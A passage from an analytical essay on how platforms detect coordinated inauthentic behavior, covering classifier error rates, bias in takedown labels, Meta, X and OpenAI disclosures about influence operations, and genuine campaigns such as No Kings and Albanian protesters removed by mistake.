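The fall in the second row comes mainly from false positives. The classifier still caught most of the new campaigns, but about four in ten of its alarms were for legitimate groups. The third row shows the effect of a lower base rate, made worse because the classifier had fewer campaigns to learn from.

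Even the third row describes easier conditions than a real site. The second row implies that the classifier flagged between a fifth and a third of the legitimate activity it judged. If one community in a hundred were a covert campaign, the same error rates would give a precision of 3 or 4 percent. Vargas and colleagues consider the classifier unfit for deployment and intend its output as evidence for human analysts.

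They also examined the ten days on which the classifier most often misjudged legitimate groups. On three of those days, the groups were responding to a major event, much as a union might on the eve of a council vote. Members of Congress were reacting to the State of the Union address and the president's declaration of a national emergency, both in February 2019, and British members of Parliament were marking Remembrance Sunday. The other seven days were fairly quiet, with no event to explain the mistakes, so a company could not solve the problem by suspending its detector on big news days.

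The classifier seems to have learned a rather crude rule that large retweet networks indicate a legitimate group and dense networks of most other kinds indicate a campaign. Under this rule, asking members to retweet one post from the union's official account would tend to count in the union's favor, while giving the same members a toolkit of ready-made posts for the same cause would count against it.

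The comparison groups also leave out the people most at risk of wrongful removal. They include elected politicians, who have staff and verified accounts, and security researchers, who are professionals in a common field, but no union, protest movement or fan club. Vargas and colleagues conclude that progress depends on understanding legitimate coordination better and collecting more examples of it.

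Silva and colleagues' more recent test had similar results. They used nine operations linked to six states and compared the operations' accounts with those of people who had discussed related topics at the same time. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random account from the operation as more suspicious than a random comparison account. Random guessing would score 0.5. Their best version averaged about 0.75, but ranged from 1.0 on one Venezuelan operation to 0.34 on one Iranian operation. A score below 0.5 means the ordinary accounts tended to look more coordinated than the operation's.

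An average can also hide a political bias. *TeleTwin* (2026) tests detectors on real and simulated discussion from the messaging app Telegram. It sets each detector's cutoff so that the detector catches 80 percent of the campaign channels, then reports what share of ordinary channels on each political side is wrongly flagged. If one side has many more false alarms, the detector has partly learned to recognize that side's politics. The same check would be worth running on landlords' and tenants' groups.

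### What the companies can measure

Companies can apply the same procedure to their private records, for instance by using a shared device as the trace instead of a shared link. Suppose the contractor runs his 500 accounts from ten phones, fifty on each. Linking accounts on the same phone produces about 12,000 links, roughly as many as in the network based on identical text. If every tenant uses her own phone, the union's device network has one link, between the organizer's two accounts. Unlike shared text, a shared phone is direct evidence of common control, which is what Meta's rule requires.

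Choosing the wrong private trace can bring back the original problem. For example, the thirty tenants on the union hall's wifi would form 435 linked pairs in a network based on internet addresses. A skilled operator may leave no such links. The Romanian intelligence documents described 25,000 TikTok accounts that each had their own address. Meta linked the freelancers in Africa partly through their nearly identical advertisements, much the same kind of evidence outsiders use.

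Outside researchers can't check how often private records settle a case. Silva and colleagues say it is extremely difficult to get data on past and current operations because most companies aren't transparent. Researchers therefore depend on the companies for evidence they can't collect themselves and for the labels they use to test their methods.

### Learning from past takedowns

All the labeled operations in the tests by Vargas, Silva and Iannucci and their colleagues are accounts that a company had already decided to remove. A classifier trained on them learns to predict the company's decisions, so it is useful only to the extent that those decisions were right and covered the full range of campaigns.

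Suppose a company has removed 100 networks, of which 80 were covert operations and 20 were genuine campaigns that it misjudged. It missed another 50 covert operations, which are now labeled as normal behavior. A classifier that reproduces all of the company's decisions has 100 percent precision and recall against the company's labels. Its true precision is 80 percent, and its true recall is 62 percent, because it catches 80 of 130 operations. A better classifier, which spared the 20 genuine campaigns and caught the 50 missed operations, would score much worse on the same test.

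The error can also compound. If the company removes what the classifier flags and adds those networks to the training data, the next version will be trained on more genuine campaigns labeled as fake. It will also be more confident about the kinds of operation the company already knew how to find. Appeals and independent investigations could interrupt this if the company corrects its labels when it reverses a decision.

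Labels also depend on the policy in force when the company applied them. Mannocci and colleagues quote Twitter's 2018 definition of an information operation, which covered manipulation the company could reliably attribute to a government or a state-linked actor. A private contractor working for a landlord would not have qualified, however many fake accounts he ran. A classifier trained on Twitter's archive may therefore learn the patterns of state-backed operations and miss operations like his. A classifier trained on Meta's older CIB cases would reflect the narrower rule that applied before December 2025.

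The label may not fit every account in a removed network. Silva and colleagues note that the companies' labels identify which accounts belonged to an operation, but not which of them coordinated with each other. Some may have posted about football for years to look ordinary. A detector that correctly finds no coordination among those accounts is still scored as wrong. Vargas and colleagues add that their data include only the operations that Twitter discovered and published, and that many more were probably still running.

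Operators also change their tactics, partly in response to removals, so a detector's success on last year's campaigns is weak evidence that it will catch next year's. In Vargas and colleagues' data, activity from different campaigns overlapped very little even within the same period, which helps explain why the classifier struggled with unfamiliar campaigns.

Some researchers get their labels in other ways. *Attentional DoS* (2026) cites one team that bought retweet bots on the black market and another that treated synchronized posting followed by immediate deletion as proof of a coordinated campaign. Bots bought this way are certain to be fake, but they are examples only of what is for sale. A union could provide similar labels for genuine campaigns by letting researchers check its membership list against the accounts that used its toolkit. They would then know which accounts a detector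 should leave alone and could count how many of those it flags.

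## What do takedown disclosures show, and what do they leave out?

Researchers test detectors mostly on networks that companies have already removed. The public learns about those networks from takedown disclosures, in which a company describes a network and explains why it removed it. Meta's list of its disclosures goes back to 2017. The company announced cases as they arose in 2018 and 2019, then published monthly reports for about two years and quarterly ones from 2022. By May 2026, it had moved to two reports a year. The slower schedule delays outside scrutiny. Meta removed the networks in its March 2026 report between October and December 2025, so outsiders had to wait two to five months to read about them.

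### What Meta publishes

Meta's March report, the *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), covers six networks. Besides the figures in the table, Meta gives each network's follower count and describes its methods.

| Origin and main target | Facebook accounts | Pages | Instagram accounts | Ad spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iran, aimed at the US | 8 | 2 | 294 | None |
| Pakistan, aimed at Pakistanis | 23 | 8 | 14 | $3,000 |
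| Russia, aimed at sub-Saharan Africa | 37 | 29 | 0 | $7,000 |
| Russia, aimed at about 20 countries | 52 | 134 | 35 | $49,000 |
| China, aimed at Taiwan | 154 | 23 | 1 | $15,000 |
| Iran, aimed at Azerbaijan | 367 | 3 | 360 | $400 |

The March report's counts for the six networks add up to 641 Facebook accounts, 199 Pages and 704 Instagram accounts. But in May, Meta (2026) told a British parliamentary committee that the networks had about 1,450 Facebook accounts, more than twice as many. Its figures for Pages and Instagram matched the report. The report is also supposed to summarize six networks besides its two long case studies, but it summarizes only four. These are probably clerical errors, but most outsiders have no list of the accounts to check the totals against.

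Meta gives the most detail on the Iranian network aimed at the United States. Its operators built a few "creator" accounts with jobs and life stories, including an American political scientist with a PhD and an Albanian cartoonist. A larger group of simpler accounts liked, shared and commented on the creators' posts to make them look popular. The creators often reshared posts by real pro-Palestinian figures and tagged them, probably hoping for a reply. After Meta removed the network, the operators came back with hastily made accounts that mostly just commented.

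This evidence is fairly convincing because it concerns people who don't exist. The tenants' union would also have a few busy accounts and many amplifiers, but an investigator would find that its members are real tenants. Being reshared by a fake network should not count against anyone, because people like the pro-Palestinian figures in this case have no say in who reshares them.

Follower counts are harder to interpret. About 41,000 accounts followed the Iranian network on Instagram, but Meta found that the network got negligible engagement from authentic communities. Meta does not estimate how many of the 41,000 were real people.

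Meta's second report of the year, published on August 27, covers twelve networks with a total of 470 Facebook accounts, 163 Pages and 1,243 Instagram accounts. One of them, a different Iranian network aimed at Americans, had only 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts but about 79,400 followers. The operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta, and connected only through US and Canadian internet addresses. They ran political meme accounts, posted anti-Republican messages and commentary on immigration and the Israel-Palestine conflict, and tagged real journalists and politicians to invite joint posts. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that Meta shared information about the operation with US law enforcement. This network had about a ninth as many accounts as the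 earlier Iranian one but nearly twice as many followers, so the number of accounts is a poor guide to an operation's audience.

The largest network in the August report came from Israel and accounted for 1,044 of the 1,243 Instagram accounts. Meta concluded that it was an influence-for-hire business, probably with several clients. It resembles the invented contractor more closely than the other networks do. Its operators set up accounts that posed as local news outlets, religious organizations and activists in countries from France to Togo, then used clusters of automated fake accounts to comment on their posts. Readers of the entry can learn that someone paid for fake outrage before France's 2026 municipal elections, but Meta named neither the business nor its clients.

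### How strong is the evidence for who did it?

Meta publishes much more about what a network did than about how it knows who ran it. In the March report, for example, it attributes the Pakistani network to Inter-Services Public Relations, the media wing of Pakistan's military. The published evidence includes stolen profile pictures, invented journalists and activists from the province of Balochistan, and advertisements paid for mostly in Pakistani rupees. This is good evidence that someone was impersonating Balochi citizens, and the currency suggests the operators were in Pakistan. None of it points to the military in particular, so readers have to trust that Meta's private records do.

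Other attributions are much vaguer. For the Iranian network with the invented students, Meta reports only that it found links to actors in Iran, which could mean a ministry, a private firm or a few enthusiasts. Companies have a good reason to withhold details, since operators who learn which mistake exposed them can avoid it next time. But without those details, outsiders can't tell a strong attribution from a weak one, and attributions do change. In December 2025, Meta updated its attribution of a long-running Iranian operation, connecting it to one known as Endless Mayfly.

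### The missing numbers

Neither of Meta's 2026 reports includes the number of accounts the company removed by mistake and later restored, or the number of networks its investigators examined and cleared. Outsiders need figures like these to estimate the precision of Meta's investigations.

Meta could publish the same report whether its investigators examined 100 suspicious networks, cleared 88 and removed twelve, or examined only twelve and removed them all. The first case would suggest that they regularly come across campaigns like the tenants' union's and leave them alone. The second would mean that either their leads are excellent or they rarely clear a network once they suspect it.

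Readers might not notice a mistaken removal either. If Meta took down the tenants' union, it could truthfully report that it had removed 501 accounts that posted the same ten texts within an hour, that some used false names, that one person ran two of them, and that a single organization had written the posts. Readers should therefore give little weight to synchronized posting and more to details the union could not have produced, such as invented careers, stolen photographs or a nonexistent research institute.

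Meta told the parliamentary committee that it had acted against about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, and that its automated systems had found 99.9 percent of them before any user reported them. That percentage is the share of removals that Meta started itself. It doesn't measure accuracy, because it would include a tenant's account that the systems wrongly flagged and Meta removed, and it leaves out fake accounts that nobody found. Few removals get a written explanation. For each of the 641 Facebook accounts in the March report, Meta acted against about 1.7 million others in the same quarter.

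### X's announcement and the data center dispute

On August 27, 2026, the day Meta published its second report, X announced that it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. According to Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (2026), X reported that 200 of them had posted "in a manner that could manipulate a legitimate debate" about AI and energy policy. The posts claimed that AI data centers were straining the power grid and raising household electricity prices. Some included AI-generated cartoons of data center operators getting rich at the public's expense.

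The announcement came several months into the argument. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), a story by the US broadcaster NPR, describes how the idea that China pays local opponents of data centers had spread among wealthy investors. In May, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum blamed some of the opposition on "foreign-sourced dark money." Kevin O'Leary, an investor whose company was planning a data center complex in Utah roughly twice the size of Manhattan, said his staff had examined internet addresses and found "two cells" in the state. He named a consultancy, Elevate Strategies, and a nonprofit, Alliance for a Better Utah.

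Both denied any connection to China. The nonprofit's communications director recalled O'Leary claiming to have evidence that it had received millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party. NPR checked the nonprofit's tax documents and found revenue of around $200,000 in 2024, about the same as in previous years. O'Leary did not respond to NPR's questions. Internet addresses would have been weak evidence anyway, since people who live in Utah would normally have addresses there.

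Also in May, the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a nonprofit that mainly promotes the cryptocurrency industry, published a report alleging that Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and American leftists were working together against data centers. NPR found little direct evidence in the report, and several of the groups named in it denied any Chinese funding.

Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and two colleagues nevertheless cited the institute's report in a June 4 letter to the FBI director and the two heads of President Trump's science and technology council. They called it evidence that "strongly suggests foreign influence campaigns" and asked for a briefing by June 18 (Gizmodo, 2026). *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* (Portuondo, 2026) describes a stronger claim, that such campaigns were at least partly responsible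 for the growing opposition to data centers in communities across the country.

OpenAI published its own findings six days after the letter. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. The first, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon," produced comments and comic strips about data centers and electricity bills. The second, "Tech and Tariffs," produced cartoons and comments against American tariffs and technology policy. The second cluster was also connected to a network of X accounts that falsely claimed hackers had compromised ChatGPT users' data.

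Politicians, investors and journalists were now making three separate claims, often together: that the accounts were fake, that they had influenced Americans, and that the movement against data centers was fake. The evidence for these claims differs greatly.

### Were the accounts fake?

The Data Center Bandwagon operators almost certainly meant to deceive, and the best evidence comes from OpenAI. They asked ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese for comments in English while posing as Americans from various backgrounds. They hid their location with VPNs, since OpenAI does not allow access from China. They also had ChatGPT polish their work reports, which covered building believable everyday personas, keeping backup accounts and preventing Facebook from noticing that the accounts were working together. OpenAI could read the operators' instructions, while a researcher who measures similar posts has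 to guess at intent.

OpenAI was more cautious about who employed the operators. It judged that those behind Data Center Bandwagon probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. In the other cluster, one user called the accounts he ran a "water army," a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters, but OpenAI could not establish which institution, if any, was in charge.

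X offered much less evidence. It named no accounts, did not explain why it suspected China, and did not describe what the other 199,800 accounts had posted. X linked only 0.1 percent of the bot farm's accounts to data centers, so the farm's total size exaggerates the data center activity X reported.

X's discovery may not have been new either. OpenAI had already listed "capacityauction" among the hashtags the operators used on X, and X's screenshots showed the same one. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm posting anti-AI data center sentiments* reports that the accounts X found had probably used ChatGPT for their images. The two companies were probably describing the same activity, at least in part, so their disclosures may not be evidence of two separate Chinese campaigns against data centers.

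### Did they influence anyone?

*X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* (Stan, 2026) describes how Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, checked X's announcement within a day. He looked for the hashtag in the screenshots using a Clemson system that keeps data from accounts X has suspended, and found 90 posts, all from January. Many linked to local news coverage of an auction in which the grid operator PJM buys future generating capacity, a cost that power companies pass on to customers. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it, and at least 59 had no engagement. Linvill called the episode a "non-story."

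His search could find only posts with one hashtag. X published no list of the 200 accounts, so nobody outside the company knows how many of them he covered. If all 59 were among the 200, 141 remain unexamined. But OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion with different data. It placed the activity in Category One, the lowest rating on the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Category One means that the posts stayed on one site and reached no wider audience.

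OpenAI's conclusion is more credible because it goes against the company's interests. OpenAI needs data centers, so it would benefit if people believed that China was behind the opposition to them. X's owner, Elon Musk, has the same interest through his AI businesses. X wrote only that the posts "could" manipulate the debate and did not say how many people had seen them. By September 1, its announcement had 3.2 million views, so it had probably exposed far more people to the bots' arguments than the bots' posts had.

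Other foreign accounts do have audiences. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) describes a Facebook account called "Indiana Life" that operates from Bangladesh, has 44,000 followers and repeatedly posts that data centers will harm the state. A similar page about Kansas also operates from Bangladesh. A fair objection to these pages is that followers may think they are run locally. But operating from Bangladesh is not evidence of Chinese direction, and the operators may have noticed that Americans click on posts about data centers.

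### Was the movement fake?

Polls are better evidence of public opinion on data centers than anything on social media, because pollsters choose whom to ask and a contractor with 500 accounts can't add them to the sample. According to NPR, 71 percent of Americans told Gallup that they somewhat or strongly opposed data centers in their communities. In *America's data center revolt is getting a boost from China-linked bots*, Josephine Walker (2026) cites a University of Pennsylvania survey from early August in which 61 percent opposed new ones in their area, up 12 percentage points from February and March. In a YouGov survey, 47 percent thought new data centers were bad for the country and 24 percent thought they were good.

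Twelve points is roughly 30 million adults. Ninety posts from January, nearly all of them ignored, could not have changed that many minds between the spring and August. Walker acknowledges in the article that the opposition is "very real," but Linvill's evidence does not support the headline's claim that bots boosted it.

Polls measure opinion, so they can't rule out that a foreign government secretly pays some of the campaigns' organizers. Linvill, who told NPR "we haven't found much," could not rule that out either. If such payments were discovered, it would be fair to criticize the organizers who took them for concealing a sponsor. But the payments would not mean that their neighbors had been duped, just as the AFL-CIO's help did not make the campaign for Medicare a sham.

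Ben Nimmo, who leads threat investigations at OpenAI, told reporters that the operation had not created a debate, because "the debate existed already." Operators often choose causes that are already popular, so a fake account's support for a cause is not evidence that the cause is fake. In Utah, O'Leary agreed to cut his project to a quarter of its original size after the president of the state senate raised concerns. By then, Alliance for a Better Utah had sued on behalf of five local residents who complained that nobody had consulted them properly.

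Takedown disclosures can still lend authority to stronger claims made by others. On July 21, the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026) sent the Justice Department a letter about foreign influence on AI that cites both OpenAI's report and the Bitcoin Policy Institute's. OpenAI had found fake accounts with almost no audience, while the institute had alleged a broad campaign on little direct evidence. A reader who sees both reports in the footnotes could easily take OpenAI's findings as proof of the institute's claims. Companies can make this less likely by reporting the number of people reached next to the number of accounts.

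### Who can check a disclosure

Linvill was able to test X's announcement because Clemson had kept the deleted posts and one of X's screenshots happened to show an unusual hashtag.

Outsiders used to have more data on takedowns. Twitter published archives of posts from the networks it had removed, which researchers such as Vargas and colleagues later used to test their classifiers. It also gave data to outside experts, the best known of whom were at the Stanford Internet Observatory. The Observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024, according to *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026). Renée DiResta helped run that work, so she has a stake in its reputation, but the analyses are public.

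She describes a division of labor in which the company might learn from its private records that a network operated from China, but not who directed it. Outsiders could follow the same operation across several sites and ask whether anyone had paid attention. Their findings supported the company's description of a network in some cases but not others. The observatory also investigated covert operations by contractors linked to the Pentagon, which makes it harder to argue that the observatory pursued only America's rivals.

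On October 26, 2022, Twitter gave a group of approved researchers the posts of six networks that had targeted the US midterm elections, three of which it had linked to China and three to Iran. Within a week, the observatory and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab had published an analysis. Of the networks' 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84 percent) had no likes. DiResta concludes that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact." With the same kind of data, a researcher could have found out in an afternoon how many people saw the 200 accounts' posts about data centers.

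Musk bought Twitter the day after that release. DiResta calls the August 2026 announcement the company's first public takedown in years, and it came without a data set.

Political pressure also weakened outside research. Some Republicans accuse the observatory and its partners of helping the government censor Americans. Sarah Rogers, a State Department official, says a now-closed office of her department took part in "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election. DiResta replies that the office sent the observatory's election project 15 relevant tips, that the researchers thought nine were worth passing on to companies, and that none included a request to remove anything.

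People can reasonably disagree about whether researchers should pass government tips to social media companies, since a company may feel pressure to act on them. That objection applies much less to studying accounts after their removal, because the analyst cannot cause a takedown that has already happened. The analyst may also be the only person able to show that the takedown was a mistake.

Meta still shares data, but with fewer people. Anyone can download its threat indicators, which are technical details such as the web addresses an operation used. Posts from removed networks go into its Influence Operations Research Archive, which only qualified outside researchers may use, according to Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), a filing under the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation. The archive contains material that was public before the takedown, but not the private records behind an attribution.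 A careful researcher should be able to use it to look for real people among the removed accounts. It would not help with networks that Meta cleared or never noticed.

A strong argument for restricted access is that it protects people whose accounts were removed by mistake. If Meta wrongly removed the tenants' union and published everything its members had written, landlords could search the posts for clues to who the forty pseudonymous tenants were. Vetting researchers prevents this, but a company that does its own vetting can turn away researchers it finds inconvenient. Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, national regulators instead decide which researchers may request data from very large platforms to study risks such as election manipulation. Researchers could try to use this process to request the figures missing from Meta's reports, including how many suspected networks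 turned out to be genuine.

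## Which genuine campaigns have been removed by mistake?

On Saturday, October 17, 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings Coalition, which organizes national protests against Donald Trump, during one of those protests. Meta apologized the same day and blamed a security system that looks for automated traffic, so Meta's rule against coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) apparently played no part. When companies admit that they removed a genuine campaign by mistake, they usually blame a spam filter, a security system or an unspecified technical error. Two removals that Facebook based on its CIB rule in 2018 also affected people who said they were genuine activists, but the company defended the removals.

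### No Kings

The No Kings Coalition's Instagram account went down at about 1:30 pm Eastern time, on a day when the coalition counted nearly 3,000 events meant to get people to vote early in the midterm elections of November 3. In an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, the No Kings Coalition (2026) wrote that the page vanished, that its administrators could not log in, and that Meta did not answer them for about 90 minutes. The page reappeared at 3:03 pm, and Meta admitted its mistake by email, but the administrators could not update the page until they regained access at 5:41 pm, more than four hours after the suspension. The coalition had earlier put that time at 5:33, according to Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026).

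Just after 6 pm on Saturday, Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, wrote that posting, sharing or commenting "at very high frequencies" can trigger automated systems, and that this had led to the suspension of the No Kings account. He called the suspension a clear error and apologized. Legum (2026), in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*, quotes the coalition's reply that it had "posted only a handful of times and livestreamed to thousands" in the previous 24 hours.

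On Sunday, Stone said instead that the account was suspended because of how it was reading content. Meta's security systems had detected a tool from Claude, the AI made by Anthropic, going through profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts, at about four times the usual volume. The requests came so quickly and in such regular order that they looked like a bot's. This explanation fits the coalition's objection better than the first, because an account can read thousands of posts without publishing any. But Stone did not say which Claude tool it was, who was running it or why. Someone may have been using it to follow what supporters were posting, which would be sensible on the day of a protest.

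If the Sunday explanation is right, the detector measured correctly, and software probably was making the requests. The mistake was to take a political campaign offline just because an account was reading posts quickly. Meta's systems could have slowed the requests or blocked the tool and left the page up. How fast an account reads posts doesn't show whether using such a tool makes a campaign inauthentic.

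Meta and the coalition also disagree about why the page came back. Stone wrote that an automated review about an hour later found that the account should not have gone down. The coalition credits "intense public backlash." Both could be partly right, since the page was down for 93 minutes and a review at 2:30 might have taken half an hour to take effect. The coalition asked for Meta's logs, which would show the sequence.

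The letter also asked why posts under #NoKings stopped loading on Instagram's desktop site for part of the afternoon. Neither of Stone's explanations covers this. There is no obvious reason why suspending one account for reading too fast would affect a hashtag that thousands of others were using. The hashtag page might have failed under heavy traffic, or the suspension might have had side effects that Meta did not describe.

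Many of the coalition's supporters suspected a political motive. Legum lists other restrictions on Trump's critics that Meta called errors, including limits on the accounts of Brazil's president, and notes that Meta gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration. Meta did not answer when Legum asked whether the administration or its allies had contacted the company about No Kings. Five Democratic senators asked a similar question. IANS's *Meta faces scrutiny over political speech* reports that nobody has shown that Meta targeted the group for its views or that the administration influenced the suspension.

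A list that contains only Trump's critics can't show whether Meta makes the same mistakes with his supporters. That would require a sample of all wrongful suspensions, with the politics of each account, which only Meta could supply. Until then, error is an adequate explanation, because a rule about bursts of traffic is badly suited to the day of a protest.

The Oversight Board (2026), a group of outside experts that Meta created to review its moderation, concluded that Meta's own safeguards should have caught the error. It asked why No Kings was not in cross-check, a program that lets Meta list important civic groups and have a person review a case before penalizing them. Being listed would probably have protected No Kings, but the program would not help the tenants' union, because nobody at Meta has heard of it.

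### Crowds that look like bots

Facebook made a similar mistake in India six years earlier. In late 2020, farmers were camping on the roads into Delhi to protest three new agricultural laws, and their unions ran a Facebook Page called Kisan Ekta Morcha, or Farmers' Unity Front. Facebook removed the Page on December 20 and restored it less than three hours later. The company said its automated systems had detected increased activity and flagged the Page as spam, and that it restored the Page once it learned the context. The organizers accused Facebook of trying to silence them. They also reported trouble posting on Instagram, but Facebook said the automated action had affected only the Page.

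A sudden rise in activity is a reasonable sign of spam for an ordinary account. If someone who usually posts twice a day suddenly posts 200 times, a spammer may well have stolen her password. But a campaign's activity also rises suddenly on the days it has been working toward. Suppose the tenants' union's page usually handles 200 actions an hour, and a system suspends any account that exceeds three times its usual rate. The page could run for months without a problem, then reach 800 actions an hour on the evening before the council votes and be suspended.

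Errors of this kind barely show up in yearly averages. An outage of four hours and eleven minutes is about 0.05 percent of a year, but this one covered most of the afternoon of No Kings. Tilly's account of why movements hold brief, huge assemblies implies that protest organizers will keep producing these bursts on purpose, so a company can expect the problem to return with every large protest. It could look up scheduled protests in advance, as it does when preparing for elections, and have a person review alarms about the groups involved on the day.

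Facebook's reference to "context" in the Indian case points to the same remedy. When the company restored the Page, the activity data was the same as before, but someone there now knew who the farmers were.

### Genuine activists removed along with fakes

The clearest case in which enforcement against CIB itself harmed a genuine campaign is the counter-protest in Washington in August 2018. Facebook disabled the event along with the fake "Resisters" Page. More than 600 people had said they would attend, and the five legitimate co-hosts had used the event to post practical information such as how to get there. Facebook then contacted the co-hosts to explain what had happened.

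Facebook was right about the Page, and it never called the removal of the event a mistake. It had evidence about who created the event, but the local organizers' objection was about who planned the protest. Facebook could have acted on both by removing "Resisters" as a host and handing the event to the other five hosts. The guest list would still have come from the operation, and the operators might have had other accounts on it. But most people on the list were going to a real protest, and Facebook could have warned them on the event page as easily as by disabling it.

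In October 2018, a few weeks before the US midterms, Facebook removed 559 Pages and 251 accounts for spam and coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB). Facebook said many of the people behind them used fake accounts, or several accounts under the same name, to push their own posts into Groups, and used sensational political stories to draw readers to ad-filled websites. The Pages included Right Wing News, the left-wing Reverb Press, and several that published videos of police misconduct. Some owners protested that they were legitimate activists or publishers with real followers who had chosen to read them.

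Facebook removed Pages on both sides of politics for their behavior, which counts in its favor. The company also acknowledged that legitimate groups coordinate, and gave grassroots organizations as an example. But it published no complete list of the Pages and no evidence for each one, so readers could not tell an advertising business with a political theme from a political campaign that sold advertisements. The two overlap a lot. A Page with a million real followers still reaches a million people even if its owner exaggerates its popularity by running ten fake accounts to spread its posts. It seems wrong to call the whole sweep an error or to assume that all 559 Pages deserved removal.

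The 2020 case in Tunisia is less clear. In early June, Facebook disabled the personal accounts of Tunisian bloggers, journalists and activists without warning, including some who had been known since the 2011 revolution. Activists put the number at around 60. Facebook attributed the removals to a technical error, restored accounts and denied trying to silence anyone. At about the same time, it announced the removal of a large network connected to a Tunisian public relations firm, which had used fake accounts and Pages to influence elections in several African countries.

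Facebook may have removed the bloggers' accounts along with the network, perhaps because an automated rule treated Tunisians who posted a lot about politics, or who had dealings with the same Pages, as part of it. The timing and location make this plausible, but Facebook did not describe the technical error, and a fault in an unrelated system could have had the same result. If the accounts were removed with the network, Tunisia is a more worrying case than Washington, because the bloggers learned only that their accounts were gone. The genuine groups in Washington had a visible connection to the fake Page, and they knew which event they had lost and why.

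### Copyright complaints

Meta's rule on inauthentic behavior forbids people from using the company's reporting tools to attack others. When Meta fails to detect a group secretly coordinating such reports, it can mistakenly remove the accounts of the people being attacked.

Activists in Albania believe this happened to them in the summer of 2026. Protests began at the end of May against a €1.4 billion luxury resort on a protected stretch of coast, linked to Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner. They grew into an anti-government movement that supporters call the Flamingo Revolution. Protesters relied heavily on Instagram, Facebook and TikTok because, they complained, traditional media gave them little coverage. By early September, Meta had blocked or closed dozens of accounts belonging to activists, journalists and Agron Shehaj, the leader of an opposition party, according to InternetUA's *Meta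 блокує акаунти албанців, які протестують проти курорту, пов’язаного з зятем Трампа* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Politico. Shehaj said hundreds of accounts were affected in one night.

The evidence that someone organized the complaints comes mostly from Repro Uncensored's *Coordinated Digital Attacks Target Activists Documenting Albania’s Flamingo Revolution*, a press release from a group that campaigns against online censorship. In most of the cases it documented, accounts received several copyright notices within minutes, videos disappeared one after another, and new profiles opened after a suspension also drew complaints. The group reports that in at least one case, the person who filed the complaints admitted receiving $1,800 in cryptocurrency to take down several accounts. According to Skai.gr's *H Meta μπλοκάρει λογαριασμούς στο Instagram που αντιδρούν στο τουριστικό project*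 (2026), users also told reporters that they had received notices about footage they had made themselves.

The pattern of notices is good evidence of organized complaints, since separate copyright owners would be unlikely to find the same activists within the same few minutes. The admission about payment would be stronger evidence, but it relies on the group's word and concerns one case. Neither shows who paid. Shehaj suggested that governments, or people they mobilize, can exploit vague rules. Sandro Gozi, a member of the European Parliament, argued that a technical problem could not have made so many accounts from one movement vanish together. Repeated complaints would explain the timing even if Meta never decided to take sides.

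Meta replied that it was reviewing the cases, that it had already restored some accounts removed by mistake, and that users can appeal. Some people who got their accounts back still could not broadcast live or publish jointly with others, and some believed that Instagram was showing their posts to fewer people. Several press freedom groups made the demand in the title of the European Federation of Journalists' *Social media platforms must protect media and public-interest accounts from coordinated manipulation* (2026).

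False copyright claims are an attractive way to get posts removed because the law pushes companies to act before they investigate. Under American law, a site is protected from copyright lawsuits over its users' posts if it removes material promptly after a valid complaint and closes the accounts of repeat infringers. The person who posted the material can contest the complaint, but the site then normally waits 10 to 14 business days before restoring it, to give the complainant time to sue. Someone who loses a protest video to a false claim could easily wait more than two weeks to get it back. The law allows damages for knowingly false claims, but a protester in Tirana is unlikely to sue an anonymous complainant in an American court. The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies to stop processing complaints from people who often file obviously baseless ones, but Albania is not in the EU.

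A similar case occurred earlier in North America. Over a weekend in September 2020, Facebook blocked the accounts of people who ran pages for Greenpeace USA, the Rainforest Action Network, and Indigenous opponents of the Coastal GasLink pipeline, which was to cross Wet'suwet'en land in British Columbia. Organizers said hundreds of accounts were blocked. Facebook told the account holders that they had violated someone else's intellectual property rights. They had all helped host an online event in May against KKR, an investment firm backing the pipeline, and they lost their accounts shortly before another online action against the firm. Facebook said its systems had removed the accounts by mistake, and it restored them within days.

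Organizers found the timing suspicious, but it doesn't show who, if anyone, filed a complaint. A single complaint about one picture on the May event, whether honest or malicious, could have led an automated system to penalize everyone listed as a host. If so, the mistake resembles the one in Washington, where the company also held every host of an event responsible for something one of them had done.

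### Which system failed

| Case | Apparent trigger | What the campaign lost | Company's explanation | Likely source of the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington counter-protest, 2018 | A fake Page had created the event | The event, permanently | The event came from a fake Page | CIB enforcement |
| US political Pages, 2018 | Duplicate and fake accounts spreading the Pages' posts | 559 Pages | Spam and CIB | Disputed; CIB and spam enforcement |
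| Tunisian bloggers, 2020 | Unknown; possibly a link to a covert network | Around 60 accounts, some for days | Technical error | Unknown; possibly CIB enforcement |
| Pipeline opponents, 2020 | Hosting the same event, and perhaps a copyright complaint | Hundreds of accounts, for days | Systems removed them by mistake | Copyright procedure |
| Kisan Ekta Morcha, 2020 | Increased activity | One Page, for under three hours | Flagged as spam without the context | Spam filter |
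| Albanian protesters, 2026 | Repeated copyright complaints | Dozens of accounts, for varying periods | Some removed by mistake | Copyright procedure |
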